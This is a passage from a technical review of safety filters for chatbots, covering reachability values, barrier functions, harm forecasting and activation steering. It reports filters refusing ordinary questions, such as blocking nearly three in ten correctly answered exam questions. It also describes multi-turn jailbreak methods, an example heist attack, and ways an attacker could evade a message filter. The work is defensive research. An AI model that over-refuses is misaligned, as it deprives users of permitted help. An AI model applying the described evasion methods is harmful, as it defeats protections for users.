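Designers could draw one boundary that protects the most vulnerable user, but the model would then refuse too many requests from everyone else. Setting a boundary for each user requires personal information and a filter that can adapt to it. Pandya and colleagues trained their filter for one fixed definition of failure and left adaptation to future work.

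Personal information can also make a chatbot less safe. A question about which medicines are dangerous together may come from a nurse or from someone in a crisis, so the reason for asking matters. Details remembered from earlier conversations can reveal that a user is vulnerable, but *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that they can also make a harmful request look legitimate.

Even with full information, people disagree about what counts as harm. The clinicians who rated chatbot replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed only moderately. Qwen3Guard has a separate label, "controversial", for such cases, so an operator can treat them more strictly in a children's app than in a research tool. *HaloGuard 2.0* leaves contested replies out of the guard's training data. This avoids training the guard on one side's answer, but the guard will still score contested replies in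 use, and those scores will depend on which clear cases the replies resemble.

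## Predicting harm before it appears

Engineers can calculate the car's safety value directly because they know how it brakes. For conversations, researchers have to start from states where harm has occurred and work backwards to those that lead there.

### Four states and a metal bowl

Written as a formula, the safety value of a state is the highest minimum margin the assistant can achieve from there on:

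*V*(*z*) = max over policies of (min over present and future turns of the margin)

A policy is a rule that picks a reply in each state. The lowest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next turn on, whichever is smaller. That gives a recursion, known as a Bellman equation:

*V*(*z*) = max over replies of min(margin(*z*), *V*(next state))

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) puts the maximum inside the minimum, which gives the same result because no reply can change the margin at the current state. Pandya and colleagues use a close variant that takes the margin at the next state.

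Consider a conversation with four states, in a kitchen where all the bowls are metal:

- A (margin 3): the child and the assistant are talking about snacks.
- B (margin 2): the child wants to make popcorn.
- C (margin 1): the assistant has told the child to microwave the popcorn in a bowl, and the child has left for the kitchen.
- F (margin −1): the microwave is on fire.

From A, the assistant can stay on the general topic or move to B by bringing up popcorn. From B, it can redirect the child to a cold snack, which leads back to A, or it can answer, which leads to C. From C, every reply leads to F, because the child is no longer reading.

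F scores −1, since nothing can undo the fire. C scores min(1, −1) = −1. The assistant can stay at A forever, so A scores 3. At B, answering gives min(2, −1) = −1 and redirecting gives min(2, 3) = 2, so B scores 2.

| State | Margin | Value if the assistant replies as well as possible | Value if it always moves on and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 |
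| F | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Harm can no longer be avoided from C, although its margin is positive and the transcript contains nothing harmful. B is safe only if the assistant redirects. For an assistant that always answers, even the chat about snacks has a safety value of −1, because it ends in a fire three replies later. A safety value therefore depends on both the state and how the assistant replies, so a value for the best possible assistant can be badly wrong for the one in use.

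### Making the value learnable

Even in this small example, the recursion has more than one solution. Because the assistant can stay at A, the value of A depends on itself, and any number from −1 to 3 satisfies the equation. The correct value is the largest of these, 3, but a learning program that started with −1 for every state would never change its estimates, because they already satisfy the recursion.

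The usual remedy adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) × margin(*z*) + γ × min(margin(*z*), max over replies of *V*(next state))

*λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that this version has exactly one solution, which approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. Each update now mixes in some of the true margin. With γ = 0.9, a wrong estimate of −1 for A becomes −0.6 after one update and eventually rises to 3. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes how this property guarantees that standard learning methods converge, at least in the idealised setting of the proof.

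Discounting also gives distant harm less weight, as if the conversation had probability γ of continuing after each turn. For the assistant that always answers, γ = 0.99 gives A a value of −0.91, close to the correct −1. With γ = 0.8, the value is +0.54, so A looks safe even though the fire is only three replies away.

### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal were the first to apply this analysis to language models, in a method called BRT-Align (after the backward reachable tube). It works at the token level, within a single reply. The state is the vector of activations in the model's 20th layer at the latest token. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so the reply is deterministic.

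The margin is calculated with a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets to detect offensive language. It equals 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, so a text rated 70% likely to be offensive has a margin of −0.2.

They trained two versions of a small network to estimate the value. The first, simpler version labels every state in a reply with the margin of the finished reply. The second starts from the first and continues training with the discounted recursion, at γ = 0.99, so that its estimate reflects the lowest margin at any point. A reply that the classifier rates as offensive halfway through but acceptable once complete would count as safe in the first version and unsafe in the second.

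The tests covered five openly available models released between 2023 and 2025. On Llama-2-7B, the recursive version caught 98% of offensive replies and passed 75% of harmless ones. The version trained on final labels caught 96% and passed 84%. Two earlier control-inspired methods, SAP and RE-Control, were useless as monitors here because one flagged nearly every reply and the other flagged almost none.

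A 25% false-alarm rate is still high. On one set of test prompts, 14% of Llama-2-7B's replies were offensive. If the error rates above hold for that set, about six in ten alarms from the recursive version would be false.

| Model | First warning, recursive version (token) | First warning, final-label version (token) | Offensive replies made acceptable, recursive version | The same, better of the two earlier methods |
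|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.5 | 85% | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 13.4 | 73% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 14.4 | 69% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 10.1 | 54% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 28.9 | 67% | 40% |

Karnik and Bansal report that the recursive version warns 7 to 10 tokens (roughly five to eight words) in advance on average. This lead time is hard to check because their published figures, shown in the table, give the position of the first warning but not its distance from the offensive words. The recursive version did warn earlier on all five models.

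BRT-Align can also steer a model's replies. When the estimated value drops below a threshold, it tries random changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest estimated value. As the table shows, this turned more than half of the offensive replies into acceptable ones on every model. The gain over all prompts was smaller because most replies were already harmless. The share of acceptable replies rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

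The steered replies were less closely related to the prompt. One reply from Llama-2-7B included a request that the reader imagine being a 5,000-millimetre snowstorm. The cause may be the size of the permitted changes. For Qwen2-1.5B, a change could be up to 100 in length, while the longest activation vector recorded for that layer was 80, so a change could be larger than the activation it was meant to correct.

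I would put more weight on a different problem.

The same classifier computed the margin, labeled the training data and evaluated the results, so any harm it misses counts as a success. It also detects only offensive language, so a polite reply that gives someone a poisonous dose has a large margin.

### A forecast of the model left alone

Karnik and Bansal define the tube in the usual way, as the states from which no intervention can prevent failure, but they compute the lowest margin along the course the model takes without intervention. In the four-state example, this is the last column of the table if the model habitually answers. Their steering results show that a harmful completion can often be prevented even after this value reaches zero, although they write that it is inevitable at that point.

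This makes the score a reasonable alarm but a poor guide to whether it is too late to redirect the conversation. No fixed way of replying can do better than the best one, so an exact forecast of the unassisted model never overstates what a good assistant could achieve, and it errs towards early intervention. But B and C both score −1, so a filter can't use the score to distinguish B, where redirecting still works, from C, where it no longer does.

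The score isn't a worst case over users either. The minimum runs over the tokens of one reply, during which the user types nothing.

Newer methods still look only a short way ahead, but they predict something different. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, take an unfinished reply, have four models write four continuations each, and average the harm scores that a guard model gives the 16 results. They then train a network called StreamGuard to predict that average. In a test on 813 unsafe replies, its largest version intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a guard that looks for harm already present. In 91% of these replies the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test could show little about how well StreamGuard predicts harm before it appears. An average also differs from a safety value. If one continuation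 in 16 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless, the average risk is 0.06, while the worst case is 1.

*AERIC* (2026) predicts from the model's activations whether harm will begin within a set number of tokens, and it targets harm expressed in polite language. On a collection of such dialogues, it ranked an unsafe reply as riskier than a safe one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its advantage is speed, since it slowed the model by 2.3%, compared with 79% for a separate guard model.

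### When the next input is a person's choice

Across turns, the recursion needs a term for the user:

*V*(*z*) = min(margin(*z*), max over replies of min over user messages of *V*(next state))

The inner minimum assumes the user sends the worst possible message, which matches Bajcsy and Fisac's demand for safety under any conceivable user behaviour. Replacing the minimum with an average can make an unsafe reply look safe. Suppose that after a reply, 95 users in 100 stop with a margin of 2, and the other 5 go on to a failure with a margin of −1. The average margin is 1.85, but the worst case is −1.

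Estimating the average risk of harm across conversations requires a model of what users will write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which estimates how often a language model gives rare harmful answers to single questions, states that extending its method to several turns would require such a model. Worst-case estimates don't require one, but they soon become too pessimistic to use. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) considers multiplying the worst-case probabilities of staying safe in each turn, and finds that a target of 0.9 for the whole conversation allows at most two turns. If the probability is 0.95 per turn, for instance, the product is 0.90 after two turns and 0.86 after three.

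How far ahead a filter has to predict depends on what counts as failure. If failure means that the model writes something harmful, the model can always avoid failure by refusing, so no state like C exists. Checking each draft reply would then be enough, provided the check recognises harmful ones. States like C arise when the harm happens outside the text, or when earlier replies have given the user most of what they need.

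A filter that predicts one turn ahead and checks only the margin would fail in the popcorn conversation. At B it would allow the answer, because C has a margin of 1, and it would intervene only at C. A filter that checks the *value* of the next state doesn't need to predict further ahead, because the value already accounts for later turns. The filter of Hu and colleagues, for example, pairs a one-step predictor with a learned barrier function, so its ability to anticipate later harm depends on what that function has learned.

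### Simulating the next replies

A system can generate possible continuations of a conversation and check where they lead, instead of learning a value. The best evidence on this comes from research on predicting personal attacks in discussions between people. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 forecasting models on Reddit debates, half of which ended in an attack. The most accurate model got 71% right and predicted attacks 3.9 comments ahead on average, but it also predicted an attack in 34% of the discussions that stayed civil.

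In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) gave the same task to nine volunteers. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 16% of civil discussions, compared with 36% for the model on the same sample, but they caught only 56% of the attacks. They tended not to raise an alarm when a tense exchange was about to calm down.

Kim and colleagues imitated this by simulating ten possible next comments whenever the model was about to raise an alarm. If more than seven were calm, the system waited. In effect, this checked whether the discussion was at B or at C. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% with no change in accuracy, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the alarm threshold to a level chosen in hindsight gave the same false-alarm rate and caught 66.8% of attacks, so simulation improved the share caught by less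 than two percentage points.

They looked only one comment ahead to limit computation. With ten options per step, there are 100 continuations after two steps and 1,000 after three. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) instead uses a model to continue the conversation until the model's output indicates that it has ended.

Longer simulations also depend on how well a model imitates people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between customers and an AI sales agent. At several points, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it more reluctant on average, but often in the wrong conversations. A forecast that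 used such a simulator would continue conversations past the point where real people would have left.

Specially trained simulators do better, though not well enough for long forecasts. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the best simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, and the next best 27.8%. Worst-case forecasts are also difficult because they depend on rare behaviour. If one user in 100 would do something dangerous, there is still a 37% chance that none of 100 accurate simulations will show it.

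### Learned forecasts several turns ahead

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAST, a system trained to forecast harm across turns without simulating the participants. It uses only the text to estimate the probability that the first harmful reply will come in one, two or three turns, or not within three. The training data were 10,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The harmless half included conversations on the same sensitive topics as the attacks, with the dangerous turns rewritten.

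RECAST predicted 88.3% of failures an average of 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. RECAST's timing error grew from 0.17 to 0.43 turns when Lin and colleagues extended the prediction horizon from one turn to five.

A lower alarm threshold raised the average lead to 3.32 turns, which is longer than the three-turn horizon. Many of those warnings must have come when the correct forecast was still "not within three turns". RECAST may therefore be partly recognising the style of an attack rather than predicting when it will succeed.

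RECAST worked much less well as a defence than its forecasting scores suggest. Lin and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against three models from 2024, and RECAST cut the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had stopped 88.3% of the successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain the gap, because one method in the training data still succeeded against GPT-4o 47.8% of the time, down from 79.2%.

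One pair of conversations illustrates how far ahead RECAST can predict harm when the user is free to choose what to ask next. Both began with four turns about preventing car theft, and RECAST estimated the risk at 0.11 or less in each. At turn 5, one user began to assemble the earlier answers into a list of weaknesses, and the estimated risk rose to 0.85. This warning came one turn before the harmful reply, but only after the user had changed what they were asking for.

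## Screening each user message with a learned barrier function

Hu and colleagues built a filter that checks each user message before the model replies, while there is still time to act. It scores the message in light of the earlier ones, and if the score is too high, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer. This is the most direct test so far of a barrier function at the turn level. The journal version of their paper, published in February 2026, includes tests on newer models and a detailed account of the filter's drawbacks.

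### How a message gets its score

A ready-made embedding model first turns each user message into 768 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small network *f* then updates the state:

*x*(*k*) = *f*(*x*(*k*−1), *u*(*k*))

Here *u*(*k*) is the embedding of the *k*-th message, and the state *x*(*k*) is another list of 768 numbers, which starts at zero. To make the state informative, Hu and colleagues trained *f* together with a second network that uses the state and the message to predict the embedding of the model's reply. The state therefore keeps information that helps predict what the model will talk about, but this may not include what makes a conversation dangerous.

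The safety predictor takes the state before the message, *x*(*k*−1), and the message itself. It estimates which score from 1 to 5 a judge model will give the reply that the chatbot is about to write. Only a 5 counts as unsafe. The predictor is tiny, with about 50,000 weights. Hu and colleagues reduce its five outputs to one number *h*, which is negative for safe messages and positive for unsafe ones, the opposite of the sign convention for the car. The filter blocks a message when

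*h*(*x*(*k*−1), *u*(*k*)) + η ≥ 0

The operator sets the threshold η, and a larger η blocks more.

In a six-turn version of the heist-film conversation, the messages score −0.5567, −0.6227, −0.0010, −0.0011, −0.2174 and +0.0002. The judge rated the first two replies 1, the next three 2 or 3, and the last one 5. With the filter on, the attacking program had to replace its sixth message. The replacement scored −0.0009, and the judge rated the reply 3.

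The scores of the blocked message and its replacement differ by only about a thousandth, while the harmless openings score −0.6. That is why a threshold of 0.001 counts as strict, and at that setting the filter would have blocked the replacement too. The scores don't approach zero steadily. They come very close to it at turn 3, move away at turn 5 and cross it at turn 6, so an operator watching them would have seen the danger seem to recede just before the harmful request.

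### Attacks as training data

Hu and colleagues started from 1,000 harmful goals and ran four automated attack methods (ActorAttack, Crescendo, Opposite-day and Acronym) against GPT-3.5-turbo. This produced 5,327 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 2,254 of them. GPT-4o rated each reply, and these ratings became the training labels.

The predictor's examples of "safe" turns thus came only from the early and failed turns of attacks, not from ordinary conversations. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter, which also updates a state with each message embedding, but only about 20% of its 437,058 training sequences were malicious.

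The labels also depend on GPT-3.5-turbo as much as on the messages. If it refused a harmful request, the turn was labeled safe because the reply was harmless, even though another model might have complied. Qadri and colleagues warned about this problem of applying a boundary learned on one system to another.

Four penalties shape the networks during training. One is for predicting the reply's embedding badly and another for guessing the judge's score wrongly. A "safe set" loss pushes *h* below zero on turns classed as safe and above zero on turns classed as unsafe. The fourth, the "safety invariance" loss, is the one that is supposed to bring in the future:

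max(0, *h*(*f*(*x*(*k*−1), *u*(*k*)), *u*(*k*+1)) + η)

It applies to every turn of a conversation except the last κ turns, where Hu and colleagues set κ to 3.

This formula scores the next message from the state that the current one leads to. That state, *f*(*x*(*k*−1), *u*(*k*)), is *x*(*k*), so the filter would compute the same score one turn later anyway, and the formula only appears to look one turn ahead. In a six-turn attack with κ = 3, the loss pushes down the scores of messages 2, 3 and 4, which trains the predictor to treat the middle of an attack as harmless.

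A safety value reflects danger that comes later. In the popcorn example, the Bellman recursion lowered the value of C because C leads to a fire. But none of the four penalties uses what happened later in a conversation to mark an early turn as more dangerous. The predictor is trained only to forecast the next reply.

### Results at the strict setting

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard collection. They left out the Acronym attack because it too often succeeded in a single turn. The table shows attack success rates without and with the filter. The first four models ran with η = 0.001.

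| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.585 → 0.040 | 0.560 → 0.235 | 0.785 → 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.600 → 0.035 | 0.565 → 0.260 | 0.725 → 0.325 |
| o1 | 0.510 → 0.090 | 0.445 → 0.280 | 0.530 → 0.210 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.200 → 0.040 | 0.215 → 0.120 | 0.095 → 0.045 |
| GPT-5 | 0.355 → 0.040 | 0.350 → 0.150 | 0.325 → 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.540 → 0.110 | 0.370 → 0.300 | 0.250 → 0.135 |

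The filter was trained only on data from GPT-3.5-turbo, but it helped every other model, including two from 2025. This is better than the warning about applying one model's boundary to another would suggest. The likely reason is that much of what makes a message dangerous doesn't depend on which model receives it. The filter was weakest against Crescendo on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where four-fifths of the attacks that had worked without the filter still worked.

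Two features of the set-up can make the filter look more effective than it is. Attacks had at most eight turns by default, but a real user can keep rephrasing, so a filter that only slows an attacker down can look like one that stops the attack. GPT-4o also labelled the training data and judged the results, so a harmful reply that it tends to rate 4 counts as safe in both training and testing.

### Three in ten exam questions

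The costs depend on the threshold. For GPT-4o they look like this:

| Threshold η | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.725 | 87.0 | 9.35 |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.485 | 0.645 | 85.1 | 9.23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.680 | 84.1 | 9.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.260 | 0.325 | 62.7 | 8.77 |

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and MT-Bench rates the quality of short conversations. (Opposite-day succeeded slightly more often at 0.0001 than at 0. A stricter filter should not let more through, so this is probably chance, and differences of a few points elsewhere deserve the same suspicion.)

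At η = 0 the filter barely lowers the MMLU score, but Crescendo still succeeds in almost half of all attempts. The large reductions in attack success come at η = 0.001, where MMLU scores fall sharply, from 66.0 to 46.7 for Llama-3-8B. Hu and colleagues count a blocked question as a wrong answer and leave the other answers unchanged, so the filter must have blocked 29% of the questions that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly. The same calculation gives 28% or 29% for each of the five models they tested this way. The percentages are similar because the filter's input is only the question, so it blocks the same questions for every model.

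Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions that come without context and that the filter never saw in training. This explanation is consistent with the predictor having been trained entirely on attacks. The problem hardly shows up in the usual tests of over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B rose only from 7.8% to 9.6%. Such questions probably resemble the harmless turns of an attack, whereas an exam question about accounting resembles nothing in the training data. For the newer models, however, the XSTest rate roughly doubled, from 5.2% to 12.2% for GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

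As a compromise, they recommend η = 0.0005. At the nearest settings with published MMLU scores, 0.0004 and 0.0006, Llama-3-8B scores 60.0 and 55.8, which means the barrier function blocks 9% and 15% of its correct answers. ActorAttack then succeeds in 5.5% and 4.0% of attempts. No chat service could refuse one ordinary question in ten, but exam questions are unusual input, and the barrier function might block fewer questions in real conversations.

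They might also fare worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a different kind of detector, which compares the gradient that a message produces in the model with a reference direction for unsafe requests. A threshold tuned on synthetic harmless conversations flagged over 90% of real ones. Choosing η requires a sample of real user messages.

As an alternative to the filter, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same attack messages, with refusals in place of the harmful replies. ActorAttack and Crescendo succeeded less often against the fine-tuned model than against the filter at η = 0 (0.070 against 0.120 for ActorAttack, and 0.265 against 0.360 for Crescendo), but Opposite-day succeeded more often (0.440 against 0.310). The fine-tuned model also refused about 22% of the XSTest questions, compared with 9% for the filtered model. The filter therefore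 refuses fewer questions that only sound dangerous, and an operator can adjust it without retraining.

### Unfamiliar attacks

To test whether the filter had merely memorised attack styles, Hu and colleagues retrained it without any ActorAttack or Opposite-day conversations. On Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack then succeeded in 17.5% of attempts and Opposite-day in 15.0%, down from 42.5% and 40.5% without a filter. With the full training data, the rates under the strict setting had been 4.0% and 15.0%, so removing the examples weakened the filter considerably against ActorAttack but not against Opposite-day.

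They also tried RedQueen, an attack absent from the training data, in versions of one to five turns. The filter reduced the attack's success, but it worked less well in longer conversations, even though it was designed for them. This may be because each update of the state builds on the previous one, so errors in *f* accumulate. *TRACE* tested the filter against seven attacks and found it strong against some and nearly useless against others.

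One experiment was meant to test an attacker who knows about the filter. At each turn, the attacking program drew three versions of its next Crescendo message and sent the one with the highest score, treating it as the most dangerous. The attack's success rate with the filter at η = 0 rose only from 0.430 to 0.435. But the filter blocks messages with high scores. An attacker trying to evade it would look for low-scoring messages that still draw out a harmful reply, so this experiment barely tests evasion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger strategies could circumvent the filter.

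### What the theorem needs and what the filter does

The predictor scores one message. The barrier function belongs to a state, and it is the highest score that any plausible next message could get there:

φ(*x*) = max over plausible messages *u* of *h*(*x*, *u*) + η

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the barrier is negative at the current state and at every state that a plausible message could lead to. A negative value at the current state means that no plausible message would draw out a harmful reply at that turn. The proof assumes that the predictor judges harm correctly.

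This is a worst-case statement about the user, of the kind Bajcsy and Fisac ask for. Unlike the rule for the car, it doesn't limit how fast the conversation may approach the boundary. The third heist message raised the score from −0.62 to −0.001 in one turn, which the conditions allow because the score stayed negative. Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter also lacks this limit at α = 1, where it amounts to a blacklist.

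Nobody can compute the maximum because the set of plausible messages is endless, so in practice the filter scores only the message that has arrived. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they introduced the worst-case message to connect the filter to barrier theory.

The two differ in the heist conversation. After the fifth message, at least one plausible continuation, the sixth message that the attacker sent, has a score of +0.0002. The barrier at that state is therefore positive, and the theorem's conditions fail. Yet the filter had scored the fifth message at −0.2174 and let it through. The filter blocked the harmful request when it came, but it did not keep the conversation inside the region that the theorem certifies.

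A corollary assumes that the recorded attack messages are the worst possible, meaning that each maximises the predictor's score. Under that assumption, the theorem's conditions require only that each recorded message score below −η and that its successor do the same. The successor's score is the next turn's score, so the second requirement repeats the first. The corollary therefore reduces to the claim that the conversation is safe if the predictor flags none of its messages.

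The assumption is also hard to believe. Attack programs write messages to get harmful replies, and nothing in that process would maximise the score of a filter they have never been run against. The first two heist messages, at −0.56 and −0.62, are very unlikely to be the most dangerous things a user could plausibly have typed.

On a more charitable reading, "plausible" covers only messages that get past the filter. The barrier is then negative at every state by definition, and the model never answers a message that the predictor classifies as unsafe. Any blocklist has this property, and the property's value depends entirely on how often the predictor is wrong, which the attack success rates above measure better than the theorem can.

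The theorem treats the user's message as a disturbance, but the filter can block the message, whereas an engineer can't block a gust of wind. Hu and colleagues define failure as harmful text, so a refusal always prevents it. The theorem's second condition guards against reaching a state where failure is unavoidable, but no such state exists when the filter can always refuse.

### Harm that starts with the reply

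The filter never touches the model's reply. It doesn't read the reply before the user sees it or record it in the state afterwards.

In the popcorn conversation, the hazard comes from the chatbot's vague instruction to "take a bowl". A filter on the user's messages can let the child's question through without ensuring a careful answer, or block questions about popcorn altogether, but it can't add "microwave-safe" to the reply.

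The same limit applies when the reply depends on chance. Hu and colleagues ran the models at a setting where the same message can get different replies, so a message may get a refusal on one attempt and instructions on the next. The predictor has to give that message a single score before the model replies. *One Turn Too Late* describes a defence that judges the candidate reply, and *BarrierSteer* applies its barrier inside the model while it generates the reply. Screening the message takes less computation, since the model never has to write an answer that the user won't see, but the predictor can't use the reply, which is the most informative evidence.

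### How much comes from the dynamics

A plain classifier that scores each message on its own would need no state, no *f* and no control theory. Hu and colleagues' ablations, in which they remove one part of the method at a time, are the best place to look for the difference. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo at η = 0:

| Version | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
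| No filter | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.785 | 67.8 |
| Without the invariance loss | 0.385 | 0.555 | 0.705 | 67.6 |
| Without the safe set loss | 0.205 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 67.8 |
| Full filter | 0.135 | 0.430 | 0.655 | 66.2 |
| Full filter, other embedding model | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.505 | 57.1 |

The invariance loss clearly helps against ActorAttack and helps somewhat against the other two. Its effect is smaller on Llama-3-8B, where adding it lowers ActorAttack from 0.245 to 0.120 and Crescendo from 0.385 to 0.360. The full filter also blocks more exam questions than either reduced version, so part of its advantage may come from being stricter. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that every version blocks the same share of harmless messages.

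The attack success rate does not change steadily with κ, the number of exempt turns. For ActorAttack, it is 0.445 with κ = 2, 0.135 with κ = 3 and 0.195 with κ = 4. Dropping the loss, which is the same as exempting every turn, gives 0.385. Hu and colleagues don't know how many turns before success an attack becomes dangerous, and they chose κ = 3 because it mostly gave the best balance. Changing the embedding model matters about as much as any of these changes. It cuts the success rate of Opposite-day on Llama-3-8B from 0.310 to 0.115 without changing the control theory, but the MMLU score falls by nine points.

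Every version in the table still has the state and the transition network, so the table doesn't show how the filter would perform without a memory.

Some of the other experiments come closer, because they use a single message. The state is then still zero, so the filter works as a plain classifier. On three collections of prompts, it recognised harmful ones about as accurately as LLaMA Guard or better. It has 115 million parameters, nearly all in the embedding model, while LLaMA Guard has 7 billion. The filter also made attacks that pack a whole multi-turn conversation into one message less successful. For GPT-4o, the success rates of two sets of these attacks fell from 0.71 to 0.15 and from 0.77 to 0.20.

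Those are cuts of 78% and 74% without memory. Across several turns, the strict filter cut the success of the three attacks on GPT-4o by 94%, 54% and 55%. The comparison is rough, because a packed message contains the entire build-up and is therefore easier to recognise, but it suggests that classification accounts for most of the filter's effect.

Evidence from related detectors is mixed on whether using earlier turns helps. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, the detector distinguished attacks from realistic harmless conversations best when it looked at only one turn at a time. By contrast, Albrethsen and colleagues' filter with memory scored 0.84 on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, while two well-known guard models scored 0.67. But those guards were also trained on different data, so memory may not explain the difference. Albrethsen and colleagues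 also send the current message to the classifier directly, as well as through the state, so that memory doesn't obscure an obvious attack.

Researchers could determine how much the learned dynamics add to Hu and colleagues' filter by setting the state to zero before every message, retraining the predictor, adjusting the threshold so that the filter blocks as many harmless messages as before, and rerunning the three attacks. The learned dynamics add little if the attacks succeed only slightly more often, whereas a large increase would mean the filter has learned something about conversations that single messages don't show.

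## Correcting the reply: steering and recovery

A filter that only blocks messages, such as Hu and colleagues', can't add "microwave-safe" to the popcorn reply. Other filters can improve a reply by adjusting the model's activations while it writes (steering) or by replacing the whole reply with a safer one.

### A correction at each token

BarrierSteer, a method by Tran and colleagues, reads the activations in the model's 20th layer at each token. A small network trained on harmful and harmless replies turns them into a score *b*, which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. If the score breaks the barrier condition, BarrierSteer changes the activations just enough to satisfy it, and the model continues from the changed activations.

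Let *h*(*t*−1) be the activations at the previous token and *h*(*t*) the ones the model has just computed. The filter looks for the movement *u* that is closest to the model's own movement, *h*(*t*) − *h*(*t*−1), and satisfies

∇*b*(*h*(*t*)) · *u* + α × *b*(*h*(*t*)) ≥ 0

It then replaces *h*(*t*) with *h*(*t*−1) + *u*. The gradient ∇*b* gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

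In one dimension, with *b*(*h*) = *h* and α = 0.5, suppose the previous state was 0.4 and the model proposes −0.2, a movement of −0.6. The condition becomes *u* − 0.1 ≥ 0. The smallest *u* that satisfies it is 0.1, which gives a steered state of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The steered state is further from the boundary than the state the model started from. A standard barrier rule would let the margin before the step fall by half, so it would accept any state down to 0.2. BarrierSteer uses the margin at the proposed state, so a worse proposal leads to a safer result. A proposal of −1.0, for example, would end at 0.9. Once the score is negative, a larger α also strengthens the push, whereas in Miyaoka and Inoue's filter it loosened the limit. Tran and colleagues set α to 0.01 in their main tests, which would put the steered state at 0.402, so the filter would do little more than cancel the model's step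 towards danger.

Operators usually have several rules, such as avoiding violence and protecting privacy. BarrierSteer can learn a separate barrier for each and merge them:

*B* = −(1/κ) × ln Σ exp(−κ × *b*ₖ)

*B* is a smooth version of the lowest score and never exceeds it. For two barriers at 0.3 and 0.1, κ = 10 gives *B* = 0.087. Adding barriers lowers *B* and makes the filter stricter. With 14 barriers all at 0.1 and κ = 10, *B* is −0.16, so the filter would treat the state as unsafe even though it is safe under every barrier. Raising κ to 100 brings *B* back to 0.07.

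Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on different categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. The model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7% with one barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. A single barrier prevented most harm in categories it had never been trained on, which suggests that the barriers largely detect the same thing.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

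The main experiments cover four openly available models from 2023 and 2024. Each table cell gives the percentage without and with BarrierSteer. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MMLU, correct | GSM8K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
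| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The training data came from the same nine fixed attack methods, applied to different harmful requests. The near-zero rates are therefore stronger evidence of generalisation to new requests than to new kinds of attack. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training, succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. Its success rate varied by 23 points across five training runs, so an operator who trained the barrier once could end up with a much better or much worse defence than the average.

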